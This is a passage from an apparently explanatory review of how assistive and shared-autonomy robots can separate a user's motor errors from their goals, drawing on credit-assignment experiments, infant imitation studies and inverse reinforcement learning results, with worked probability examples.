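A person with a θ of zero cares only about the average distance. A positive θ means the person likes variability, and a negative θ means they dislike it. Of the 14 people analysed, nine were risk-seeking, two were risk-averse, and three were indistinguishable from neutral. The fixed distance was 10 centimetres. For a gamble with a variance of 5 square centimetres, the formula implies that the most risk-seeking person (θ = 0.46) would accept an average distance of up to 12.3 centimetres, while the most risk-averse (θ = −0.2) would accept at most 9 centimetres.

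The same researchers found caution instead in a task closer to teleoperation. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) had people steer a randomly jittering virtual ball to a target. People lost points for ending up off target and for steering effort. They behaved as if they disliked variability, and they changed how strongly they steered as the jitter changed. A robot might mistake those changes for a change of goal. The two results also suggest that attitudes to risk depend on the task, so a robot shouldn't assume that a user's caution in one activity holds in another.

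### How much allowance should a robot assume?

Designers can reasonably assume that a robot's user will aim away from danger, and further away when their movements are less reliable. Designers have much less reason to trust the size of that margin. The best evidence that people choose it well comes from single, practised reaches by people without motor impairments. Fetching a cup from a crowded shelf requires a whole path and a sequence of movements, and people plan both badly. Wolpert and Landy describe an experiment in which people crossed a surface where some regions carried a higher penalty per centimetre than others, and their routes earned 30 per cent less than the best ones. When people had to hit two targets within a fixed time, they spent too long on the first, even if the second was worth far more, and training did little to change this.

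The robot could make the allowance itself, but it would have to determine whether the user already has. In the worked example with a σ of 5 millimetres, suppose the user aims at 12.2 millimetres and the robot adds another 2.2 for safety. The average score falls from 90 to 85, barely above the 84 they would get with no allowance.

For a shakier user, the two possible errors are not equally bad. With a σ of 10 millimetres, a user who aims at the centre loses 11 points per touch if the robot wrongly assumes they have already allowed for their noise. If the user and the robot both make the full allowance, the average is still about 20 points, although the arm misses the target nearly four times in five. It is therefore safer for the robot to add a margin that may be unnecessary when the user is very imprecise and an accident would be serious.

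Measuring a user's aiming bias would be better than guessing it. Since people in the button-pressing task kept much the same bias for nine days, a short calibration game with known rewards and penalties could show whether someone habitually aims too close to danger or too far from it. The game would have to resemble the real task, and the robot would need to repeat it when the user tires or switches interfaces.

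## How do people tell a bad movement from a bad choice?

A diner who knocks over a cup of coffee while reaching for it blames their hand and still likes coffee. A robot that learned only from outcomes might conclude that the coffee was a bad choice, because the person chose it and got nothing from it. After a failure, a person has to work out whether they carried out the action badly (an execution error) or picked the wrong action (a selection error). Psychologists call this the credit assignment problem. The distinction is close to the one between a slip and a mistake.

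### The same odds, by key press or by reach

In *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning* (2016), McDougle, Boggess and colleagues studied the problem with a "two-armed bandit", a game named after slot machines. On each of 600 trials, people chose one of two targets and won points (a hit) or nothing (a miss). One target gave frequent hits worth few points, the other gave rare hits worth more, and the two swapped roles several times. The two targets always had the same expected value, just as a 90 per cent chance of 10 points is worth the same as a 10 per cent chance of 90. No strategy could beat another, so any steady preference came from how people reacted to hits and misses.

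Three groups of 20 people took part. The first group chose targets by pressing a key, and the researchers told them they had no control over whether a target gave a reward. The other two groups had to reach 15 centimetres to a tiny target within 400 milliseconds, without seeing their hand, and understood that they would score only if they hit it. One of these groups saw a cursor where their hand had supposedly ended up. The other learned only whether they had hit or missed.

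In fact, the computer had fixed the same hits and misses in advance for all three groups. If someone hit the target on a trial that was supposed to be a miss, the cursor appeared slightly outside it. People did not notice the deception, and after a false miss they adjusted their next reach as if the error had been real.

People who pressed keys preferred the safe target, as people usually do in such games. Those who saw a cursor preferred the risky one, and those who reached without a cursor had no clear preference. Failures discouraged people from choosing a target much less when the failures looked like their own movement errors.

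### How a learner can shift the blame

McDougle and colleagues explain this with a "gating" model, in which a movement error partly blocks a failure from changing the target's value:

after a hit: new V = V + α_hit × (r − V)

after a miss: new V = V + α_miss × (r − V)

V is what the person thinks the target is worth, and r is the number of points they just received, which is zero after a miss. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. The learning rates α_hit and α_miss, which lie between 0 and 1, set how far a hit or a miss moves V. The model turns values into choices using the same exponential rule as the noisily rational model.

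Suppose a person values a target at 50 points and then misses. If α_miss is 0.4, the value drops to 30, so the person blames the target for much of the miss. If α_miss is 0.05, the value drops only to 47.5. The model has no separate quantity for blaming the movement, but a low α_miss has that effect because the person's value for the target barely changes.

The ratio of the two rates also determines whether someone seeks or avoids risk. If a target hits with probability p and pays R points, its value in the model settles on average at:

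V = p × R / (p + (1 − p) × α_miss / α_hit)

For example, a risky target might offer a 30 per cent chance of 70 points, and a safe one a 70 per cent chance of 30 points. Both are really worth an average of 21 points per attempt.

| α_miss compared with α_hit | Learned value, risky target | Learned value, safe target |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 12 | 16 |
| Equal | 21 | 21 |
| A quarter as large | 44 | 27 |
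| Zero | 70 | 30 |

In the model fitted to people's choices, the learning rate after misses (α_miss) was high for the key-pressers, lower for both reaching groups, and very low for the one with the cursor. The learning rate after hits was similar in all three groups. People's choices did not depend on how far the cursor landed from the target, so they seemed to treat all misses the same.

A rival model, in which people estimate a target's payoff separately from their chance of hitting it, fitted the data better for the key-pressers and the group without a cursor. The gating model fitted better only when people could see their errors. Gating could be automatic, whereas the rival model requires people to have some estimate of their own skill.

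### An automatic signal or a belief about control?

When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also predicts what the person will see and feel. A mismatch between the prediction and the result is called a sensory prediction error, which researchers think the cerebellum computes. Therrien and Wong (2022), in *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently*, point out that someone who reaches accurately towards the wrong place fails at the task but has no sensory prediction error. The signal would therefore be ideal for telling a motor error from mistaken intent.

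McDougle and colleagues had two reasons to think that people use it automatically. In a second experiment, they told some reachers that they could not control where the cursor landed, and told some key-pressers that how they pressed would decide the outcome. Neither instruction changed people's choices. They then tested ten people with cerebellar degeneration and ten healthy people of similar age. The patients preferred the safe target whether they pressed a key or reached, as if they did not discount their motor errors. This evidence is fairly weak because, although the patients took significantly fewer risks than the healthy group in the task with the cursor, the overall test of whether the groups' patterns differed across the three tasks was not significant.

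Four of the same researchers then found evidence against their own explanation. In *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency*, Parvin, McDougle and colleagues (2018) weakened the sensory prediction error by showing the cursor two seconds late. People still preferred the risky target, though somewhat less than when the cursor appeared immediately. The preference was also weaker in a group that saw the cursor immediately but waited two seconds longer for the next trial, so the extra time seemed to matter more than the error signal. The comparison between the two slower groups only weakly supports the claim that the signal had no effect.

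Their second experiment, with 80 people, is more convincing. The researchers told half the participants that misses came from inaccurate reaches, and the other half that the target had failed to pay. Nobody saw where their hand had gone. After each miss, half of each group saw a cursor straight ahead, midway between the targets, and knew it would appear there whatever they did. Their reaches gradually shifted away from the cursor, so it did produce an error signal, but it had no effect on which target they chose. Participants' beliefs about control did affect their choices. Those who thought the target was to blame preferred the safe one, while those who thought their own accuracy decided the outcome showed no consistent preference.

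The two studies may disagree about instructions because people in the earlier one still believed that they controlled the cursor. Even when the researchers told them they had no control, the cursor moved with their hand and landed near the target they had reached for. The later study removed this conflict by hiding people's accuracy and putting the cursor in a place unrelated to their reach. It also had 20 people in each group instead of 10, which made it more likely to detect an effect.

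Parvin and colleagues use an idea from Green and colleagues (2010) to explain why belief in control matters. A miss caused by motor noise is random and gives little information about the next attempt, whereas a target that caused a miss may well fail again. In their model, people who believed they were in control changed their estimate of the chance of a hit less after each result. For instance, one miss lowers an estimate of 50 per cent to 35 per cent with a learning rate of 0.3, but only to 45 per cent with a rate of 0.1.

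Motor errors aren't entirely random, however. Chaisanguanthum and colleagues measured drift in monkeys and baseball pitchers, which means that one miss predicts the next to some extent. People who treat every miss as independent will be too optimistic about their next attempt when their aim has drifted.

The cerebellum may still have a role. Therrien and Wong describe an experiment in which people with cerebellar degeneration learned to change their reaches from success-or-failure feedback alone, but more slowly than healthy people. One explanation is that these patients attribute too much of the variation in their reaches to motor noise, so they can't tell which deliberate change led to success. This is compatible with Parvin and colleagues' work if the cerebellum helps measure the movement error and the person's beliefs determine whether that error could explain a failure.

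### A weaker learning signal after a miss

In *Neural Signatures of Prediction Errors in a Decision-Making Task*, McDougle, Butcher and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in the brain. People in a scanner reached for one of three virtual slot machines, which each paid ten cents on 40 per cent of trials. On the other trials, either the cursor hit the machine but there was no payout, or the cursor missed. The machines differed only in how often each kind of failure occurred.

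People were more likely to switch machines after an unpaid hit than after a miss. After a miss, they switched about as rarely as after a win. They were also more likely to stay after a large miss than a small one, perhaps because a large miss is a clearer sign of a bad movement. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, the size of the error made no difference.

The researchers focused on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards. Its activity tracked the size of the reward prediction error after wins and unpaid hits, but they detected no such relationship after misses. The relationship differed significantly between unpaid hits and misses, so the result doesn't rest only on failing to detect it after misses.

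Some people may have ignored misses because they suspected the computer of causing them. When asked how sure they were that they had controlled the cursor, they gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (fully) to 7 (only partly). Yet they corrected their reaches after false misses, and whether a miss was real or false did not predict whether they switched. The researchers also ask whether a knock to the hand from outside would weaken the signal in the same way. This matters for teleoperation, where a sticky joystick or a lagging connection may cause the failure.

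Because of these findings, they reinterpreted the earlier result with patients. People with cerebellar degeneration may avoid risky targets because they doubt they can hit them, even if they know whether a miss was their own fault.

Success and failure also influence how people correct their movements. *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* considers a model in which people correct less when they expect to succeed:

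next aim = current aim + (1 − expected reward) × β × error

In this formula, β is a learning rate, unrelated to the rationality coefficient. If β is 0.5 and someone misses by 2 centimetres, they correct by 0.8 centimetres when their expected reward is 0.2, but by only 0.2 centimetres when it is 0.8. An operator who has been doing well might therefore leave a new error uncorrected, and a robot could wrongly conclude that the error was intentional.

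### How infants judge other people's failures

Observers can't feel another person's sensory prediction errors, so they have to rely on outward signs. Even infants seem able to use these signs. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with each of five unfamiliar toys. For example, he tried to press a button with a stick but missed it to the left, then to the right, then above. He showed no disappointment and never mentioned what he was trying to do.

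The ten infants who saw only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five actions, and ten others who saw the adult succeed completed 3.8. Infants who saw no demonstration, or saw the adult handle the toys without trying to do anything in particular, completed about one. Almost none of this depended on practice, since eight of the ten infants who saw failures completed the action with the first toy.

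Meltzoff then showed 60 other infants a failed attempt to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. Half saw a person's fingers slip off the ends, and half saw mechanical pincers make much the same movement. Of the infants who watched the person, 60 per cent then pulled the toy apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the machine, although both groups paid close attention. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age understand people's actions in terms of goals, but not a machine's movements.

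Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suggest the simpler explanation that the failed attempts may have shown the infants what the toys could do. A string of beads that brushes the rim of a cylinder before falling draws attention to both, and an infant might then drop the beads in without thinking about what the adult wanted. To test this, they showed some infants only the toys before and after the action, with a screen hiding the adult's hands. Others saw the relevant parts next to each other but no attempt to join them. Within 20 seconds, these infants completed as many of the actions as those who had seen failed attempts or full demonstrations.

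When Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each infant did, the full demonstration led to more completed actions than the failed attempt did. This is a problem for Meltzoff's interpretation, because an infant who understood what the adult wanted should have been able to do it straight away. The toys alone don't easily explain why the pincers had so little effect, but Meltzoff tested the pincers with only one toy.

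Experiments with spoken cues avoid part of this problem because the infants don't have to work out how an unfinished action should end. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult performed pairs of actions on objects that then did something interesting. The adult said "There!" to mark an action as intentional and "Woops!" to mark it as accidental. The 20 infants copied almost twice as many of the actions marked as intentional as of those marked as accidental.

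Tone of voice may be enough to tell an intentional action from an accidental one. According to Medical Xpress' *English or Greek, toddlers watch the tone* (2012), Gattis and Sakkalou repeated the procedure in Greek with toddlers who had never heard the language. The toddlers still copied more intentional than accidental actions, and copied the intentional ones as often as when they knew the words. Sakkalou (2013) followed 37 infants and found that those who selectively copied goal-directed actions at 13 months, using cues from the objects, also did so at 14 months, using cues from the voice. This suggests a general ability to interpret actions, though a tendency to watch adults closely might produce the same pattern.

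### What a robot could copy

Several of the cues that people use have a rough equivalent in teleoperation, but each can mislead.

| Cue to an accident | What a robot could look for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tries that miss on different sides | Commands scattered around one object | A biased or drifting operator always misses on the same side |
| "Whoops", or its tone | Sound from a microphone near the operator | Many people slip silently, or exclaim at something else |
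| A hand slipping off an object | A sudden change of force or grip on the joystick | Spasticity or a loose joystick can look the same |
| A large miss | A command far outside the person's usual spread | The person may have changed their goal |
| The person could have controlled the outcome | Whether the arm was following the person or its own assistance | The person may be wrong about which of them was in control |

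A robot could use such cues to decide how much to learn from a failure. Suppose it estimates the cup's value to the user at 50 and uses a learning rate of 0.4, and an attempt to grasp the cup fails. If the robot attributes the failure to the choice, the estimate falls to 30. If it calculates a 90 per cent probability that the hand slipped, it could multiply the learning rate by 0.1, and the estimate would fall only to 48. Unlike an all-or-nothing rule, this method accounts for uncertainty about the cause.

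A robot learner should also discount lucky accidents. The gating model gives a target full credit for every hit, but a jerk of the hand can produce apparent success, such as a firm grip on the wrong object. Infants in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues were less likely to copy accidental actions than deliberate ones, even though something interesting had followed the accidents.

Whether a miss should count against a choice also depends on who will make the next movement. In the earlier example, hitting the risky target scores 70 points, but the person hits it only 30 per cent of the time. The target is worth an average of 21 points per attempt to that person and 70 to a robot arm that never misses. A person who ignores every miss will keep choosing targets that are too hard for them. A robot that is about to take over the grasp should therefore ignore the person's misses when it estimates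 what they want, but count them when it predicts how well the person would do alone.

Choices can be misleading even when people make no motor errors, because people avoid actions they expect to be difficult. In *Decision heuristics in contexts integrating action selection and execution*, Dundon, Colas and colleagues (2023) had 53 people choose between two cursors and steer the chosen one into a dock. The better choice depended on the route, but people chose the cursor with the more natural key layout 62 per cent of the time. Likewise, someone with a tremor might always take the plain mug at the front of the shelf because their favourite cup is behind a row of glasses. A robot that learned from these choices would keep bringing the plain mug.

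A person judging their own reach knows where they were aiming and can compare that with where their hand went. The robot can't make this comparison because it receives only the measured action, not the intended one. It could ask the person, but people can be wrong about their own errors. In the first experiment by Parvin and colleagues, the computer altered the feedback on about half of all trials, and people still behaved as though they were responsible for the misses.

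Shared autonomy could cause the same confusion without deliberate deception. If the robot's assistance pushes the gripper off course, the operator may blame their own hand and try again for the same object. An operator who believes the robot is responsible for accuracy may instead give up on that object and choose another. Nobody in these experiments was steering a robot, so the size of the effect in teleoperation is unknown. But a robot that learns from what people choose after a failure needs to estimate what they think caused it, and showing them when its assistance changed the movement can help.

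## Can errors and goals be separated by watching behaviour alone?

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the person wants the cup when the joystick registers "left", towards the glass. How far this should change its estimate depends on the person's slip rate, the share of pushes that go the opposite way from the one they meant. If slips are this person's only errors and happen 5 per cent of the time, someone who wants the cup pushes left 5 per cent of the time, and someone who wants the glass does so 95 per cent of the time. Weighting these figures by the robot's starting estimates gives:

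P(cup | left) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

With a slip rate of 30 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The robot should therefore head for the glass in the first case and continue to the cup in the second, even though the input was the same.

| Slip rate | Probability of the cup after one "left" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.001 |
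| 5% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column assumes that each slip is independent of the one before, so it overstates the evidence if the person's hand is drifting.

Neither a single push nor a long recording of pushes is enough to show how often a person slips. Suppose the robot records 1,000 pushes from this position, 300 to the left towards the glass and 700 to the right towards the cup. A person who wants the cup and slips 30 per cent of the time would produce this record, but so would a person who wants the glass and slips 70 per cent of the time. Most people would dismiss the second explanation because they assume that others usually push towards what they want, which is a reasonable assumption but doesn't come from the recording.

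### Any goal can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between what the person wants and what they do. For someone steering a robot, that would include tremor and false beliefs about the controls as well as poor choices.

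They then give the observer every advantage. It knows how the environment works and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't teach it anything. A planner and a reward together explain the person's policy π if:

p(R) = π

Any reward R is compatible with the observed behaviour π, because R can be paired with a planner p that produces π whatever reward it receives. For example, the person may want to smash both the cup and the glass, but make exactly the errors that lead them to fetch the cup.

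This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which more varied observation can reduce. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few of them, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible states. If someone who makes no errors moves towards the cup, the robot can swap the cup and the glass to see whether the person wants the object or the place. But if the errors are unknown, the person might err differently after the swap.

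A robot that learns goals from behaviour alone could have high regret, which is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' theorem that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so that one could be the human's.

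### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that explain the policy can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
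2. Three absurd pairs need almost nothing beyond the policy. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In the second, the person's only wish is to make exactly the movements they make. In the third, the person hates every one of those movements and always picks the worst option.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A realistic pair needs extra information about which actions were errors and how large the errors were, so it is more complex.

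Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, is an example of the extra information needed to separate errors from goals. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include its size for each product. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds, so behaviour alone doesn't settle these details.

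The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The other steps depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the absurd pairs briefly. Simplicity still fails to identify the true pair when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

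Another part of their result doesn't need the fourth step. If both halves of the true pair are reversed, the person wants the opposite of what they really want and plans in the opposite way. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The person who wants the glass and slips 70 per cent of the time is a small example.

False beliefs can hide a goal in the same way. In an example from the paper, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that her hand is better. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls the bet in both cases, although her goals are opposite.

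Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they err, which it can't derive from observation. People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. For a robot arm, simple assumptions may be enough. To interpret the 1,000 pushes, it only needs to assume that the person slips less than half the time.

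### What weak assumptions restore

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little a machine needs to assume. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because someone who always pursues the opposite of their goals is also consistent. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

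They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who moved around a grid, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Learning the bias gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned inexactly, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. The assumptions removed the obstacle in principle, but learning the errors from data remained difficult even with simulated people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses examples with known rewards to learn how people behave.

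If the reward is known and there are some limits on what a person could believe, their choices are also evidence about their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of inferring the beliefs of a serving player whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. A robot can use the same approach to learn what its user expects the controls to do.

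A new user's errors change with practice, which makes old recordings less reliable. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve at a task. They prove that some methods can infer the learner's reward under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

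Even with the correct form for the errors, a researcher may not be able to separate them from goals in practice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that a researcher with enough data and an accurate model of how people produce their behaviour can in principle estimate the model's parameters. It is less clear how much data is enough and which biases would show up in it.

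### Separating costs from motor noise

Motor science can supply an error model with much more detail than a slip rate. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, use one to infer what a person is trying to achieve from the path of their hand. Optimal control calculates the best movements for given costs, and inverse optimal control works backwards from the movements to the costs. In one dimension, their model of the arm is:

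xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + v ξₜ + c uₜ εₜ

Here xₜ is the state of the arm at moment t and uₜ is the command. The constant a describes how the arm moves by itself, and b describes how it responds to the command. The random numbers ξₜ and εₜ follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. The size of the constant noise is set by v, and the size of the signal-dependent noise by c.

In the model, the person also sees the arm imperfectly, keeps a running estimate of where it is, and chooses the commands with the lowest expected cost. The observer sees only the arm's path. For each candidate set of costs, the method calculates how such a person would move and how probable the recorded paths would be, allowing for everything the person might have believed along the way. It selects the costs that make the recorded paths most probable.

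In their main test, a simulated arm with one joint reached for a target. The method had to recover three costs: for effort, for still moving at the end and for still accelerating at the end. The researchers gave the method the correct noise model, because motor scientists often know a person's noise better than that person's costs. The table shows the typical error in the estimated costs, on a logarithmic scale.

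| Noise assumed when inferring the costs | Error |
|---|---|
| Correct signal-dependent noise | 0.027 |
| Constant noise of the right average size | 0.702 |
| Signal-dependent noise left out | 1.766 |

A person's average noise level is a poor substitute for a model in which their noise grows with the command. Without the right noise model, the method attributes some of the effects of noise to the person's preferences.

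Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to recorded reaches by a macaque monkey. Reaches simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones. This is a weaker test because nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and other combinations of costs and noise might have fitted too.

Two years later, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, estimated the noise and the costs together. Their method also handles arms whose response to a command depends on their posture, by treating that response as approximately linear near the recorded path. In the reaching task, a simulated arm with two joints moved to known targets. The method had to recover the costs of effort and of still moving at the end, as well as the person's motor and visual noise. It was tested on 100 sets of these values, with 50 movements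 for each set.

The median error was 11 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an older method that treats variability as randomness in the person's choices and does not model imperfect sight. In a navigation task, the errors were 31 and 199 per cent. Costs and noise can be separated in these simulations because they affect movements differently. For example, a high cost of effort makes the person care less about reaching the target, while high motor noise makes repeated movements more varied.

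In another simulation, the person had to reach a target in a dark part of a room but could see their own position well only near a light, so they first went to the light, away from the target, to find out where they were. Straub and colleagues had not given the simulated person any preference for the light. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision, while the older method inferred that the person wanted to be in that part of the room. Both methods identified the target. Similarly, an operator might move a gripper aside to see the cup better, and a robot with no model of what the operator can see might conclude that the operator likes that side of the table.

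All the data in the 2023 experiments came from simulated people who behaved as the method assumed. The results show that costs and noise can be separated when the observer knows the form of both. But real people don't always plan optimally, and under this method a lasting aiming bias, like the one Ota and colleagues found, would have to count as an unusual cost or extra noise. Straub and colleagues warn that their method probably won't work with many unknown values, because different combinations could then fit the data equally well.

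### One cost function for everyone?

If one cost function described how everyone moves, a robot could learn it once and use each new person's data to estimate their noise. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a function in recordings of 15 people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures. They combined seven terms, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque (turning force), and let the importance of each vary during the movement.

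A single cost function, fitted to one reach per person from each posture, predicted people's joint angles better than an earlier method whose costs stayed constant during a reach. Mehrdad and colleagues report that the average error fell by about 27 per cent, from 15.4 to 11.2 degrees, but the 11.2 seems to be a copying error, because it also appears in their results for one posture under individually fitted costs. The single function's errors for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, about a fifth lower than the earlier method's. Costs fitted separately to each person and posture gave an average error of 9.6 degrees.

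The inferred objective penalised joint acceleration most, particularly at the beginning and end of the reach. But the method does not model motor noise, so someone who accelerates gently to keep their movements accurate will appear to dislike acceleration itself. A robot that copied this apparent preference would accelerate gently even where its steadier arm could accelerate harder and stay accurate.

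The flexibility of the costs is another reason for caution. Their importance can change after every two samples of the recording, so the method has many values to adjust. With enough freedom, such a cost function comes close to explaining movements by assuming that people want to make exactly the movements they make, which is absurd. Sharing one function across people and postures limits this freedom. The method also has to be given the distance to the bar, so it explains how people reach but doesn't infer which object they are reaching for.

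### How a wrong error model distorts the goal

More data can make the robot more confident in the wrong goal if it assumes the wrong kind of error. Suppose the cup lies at 90 degrees and the glass at 110. The person wants the cup, but a badly mounted joystick adds 12 degrees to every push, so the pushes average 102. The robot assumes that pushes are normally distributed around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Each push at 102 degrees multiplies the odds in favour of the glass by about 1.5. A robot that starts out 90 per cent sure of the cup will be about 86 per cent sure of the glass after ten such pushes, and 99.7 per cent sure after 20.

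*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which wrong assumptions are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. The noisily rational model is fairly robust, because the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one as long as the person, in every situation, chooses the best actions more often than any others. A user whose tremor sends 30 per cent of pushes the wrong way meets this condition, but a user who has the joystick directions reversed does not. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any error in its assumptions.

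They also prove that a wrong rationality coefficient β leaves the ranking of policies intact, because it only rescales the inferred reward. In the earlier example, β decided whether one push to the left meant the glass because it affects how much the robot infers from each push. That effect matters a great deal after one push and much less after thousands.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how the world responds to actions, or about the person's discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an error in either, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error would do little harm.

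The reason is that some very different rewards lead to the same behaviour. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour can reveal a reward only up to a "potential", even when the observer's model is correct. A potential Φ gives each state s a number, and the following amount can be added to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing what the person does:

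γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 1,000 when the gripper is at the glass and zero elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. The person gains 990 points on arriving at the glass and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. Discounted back to the time of arrival, the loss is also 990, so the two cancel. If the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the rewards stay the same, the discounted loss is only 980, which leaves a reward of 10 points for touching the glass. Increasing Φ can make this unintended reward arbitrarily large.

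Small errors in measuring behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward when someone is almost indifferent. If a person pushes right 50.1 per cent of the time and left 49.9 per cent, a tiny measurement error is enough to reverse their apparent preference.

These are worst cases, and a robot choosing between a cup and a glass does not consider every possible reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is still included. This restriction helps when the objects on the table are known.

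### What breaks the tie

**Trials with a known goal** measure the errors directly. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to slip rates of 5 and 30 per cent. In the original example, one "left" would lower the probability that the person wants the cup from 0.90 to 0.66. But if the person first fetches a cup on request, and one of their 20 pushes goes the wrong way, the lower slip rate becomes about 55 times as probable as the higher one. The same "left" would then lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.34. This method requires that the person accept the assigned goal and make the same kinds of error when pursuing a goal of their own.

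If a robot assumes that a person makes the same kind of error across several goals, it can detect a bias without knowing any of the goals for certain. When someone's reaches for a cup, a bowl and a plate all end three centimetres to the left, a single bias explains this better than an intention to touch the table beside each object. The comparison fails if the person's errors depend on the task, which Shah and colleagues consider likely for tasks that differ a lot.

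Physical limits on motor error rule out some explanations of an operator's behaviour, but they don't apply to false beliefs about the controls. A tremor that reverses direction several times a second can't hold a joystick to the left for three seconds. If slips are rarer than correct pushes, the reversed explanation of the 1,000 pushes is also impossible.

A second signal, such as gaze, helps if its errors have different causes from the joystick's. Suppose people look at the object they want 80 per cent of the time and at the other object 20 per cent of the time. If the person looks at the cup while the joystick registers "left", the probability of the cup rises from 0.32 to 0.65 with a slip rate of 5 per cent, and from 0.79 to 0.94 with a slip rate of 30 per cent. With gaze included, the robot should go to the cup in either case. But people also look at obstacles, and someone who has mistaken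 the glass for the cup will look at the glass and push towards it.

Asking the person is the most direct remedy, but the answer can also contain errors. If they answer with the same joystick, pushing right for the cup, and are as likely to slip as before, a "right" exactly cancels the earlier "left" and the probability of the cup returns to 0.90, whatever the slip rate. A spoken answer, or a button that is hard to press by accident, would give the robot more information.

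The robot can also change the situation and watch the response. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and misjudge the results. If someone overlooks a fixed share of their successes, their choices are identical to those of an unbiased person whose options succeed less often. For example, a person who notices only 80 per cent of successes with an option that works half the time will act like an accurate observer of one that works 40 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which person they are watching.

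Deliberately making an option fail can distinguish a person who judges outcomes accurately from one with confirmation bias. After enough failures, the accurate person gives up on the option, while the biased person explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't identify someone who overlooks successes, because they recognise failures just as an accurate person does. Unlike the observer in this theorem, a robot arm can often use its camera to record whether a grasp succeeded. It could then compare the person's choices with the real success rate, without causing failures on purpose.

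## How do shared-autonomy robots infer a goal from imprecise commands?

A robot helping someone fetch a cup starts with assumptions about which goals are possible and how people err, because it can't run calibration trials before every movement. It then revises its estimate of the goal with each command while the arm is moving. The usual method is Bayesian inference, the same calculation that gave the cup a probability of 0.79 after one "left" from a person who slips 30 per cent of the time.

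### From a command to a belief

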